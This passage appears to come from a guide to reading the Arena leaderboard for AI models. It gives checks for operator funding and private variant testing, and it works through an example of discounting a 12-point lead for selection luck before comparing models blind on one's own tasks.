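1. Find out who pays the operator. If it sells services to labs but doesn't name its customers, assume that any large lab might be one. This alone is no reason to change a score.
2. Find out what the operator withheld, such as results for unreleased models or votes it discarded.
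3. Find out how many variants each lab tested. If the number is secret, allow for many.
4. Check whether people cast the votes after the model's release.
5. Look for a source that neither lab pays and that tests something similar.

Suppose one model leads another by 12 points on Arena, and the leader's score comes entirely from votes cast during private testing. In Arena's own simulation of 50 identical variants, luck raised the winner's score by about 11 points. Subtracting that leaves a one-point lead, equivalent to winning 50.1% of battles. If each model has 3,000 votes, the margin of error on the gap is about 18 points, so the remaining lead is far too small to matter.

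That deduction is too harsh if the score includes fresh votes. A better estimate is

deduction = 11 × test votes in the score / all votes in the score

If the score combines 3,000 test votes with 9,000 fresh ones, the deduction is less than 3 points and the lead is still about 9. If Arena discarded the test votes, no deduction is needed. The deduction is also too large if the lab tested only two or three variants. If both labs chose their models in the same way, both scores are inflated by a similar amount and the lead stays close to 12.

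The discount is too small if the lab's variants really differed and it picked the one that Arena's voters liked best. That advantage will still appear in fresh votes, and it could account for the whole 12-point lead if the other lab tested only one variant. No discount can correct for this, so readers have to decide whether they want the same things from a model as those voters do.

The style-controlled table can show whether the lead depends on long answers. Readers can also test both models on 100 tasks of their own, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so this test would reliably reveal only a strong preference, equivalent to a lead of 70 points or more on Arena. But if neither model stands out after 100 tasks, a 12-point Arena lead is a poor reason to pay more for the higher-ranked model.
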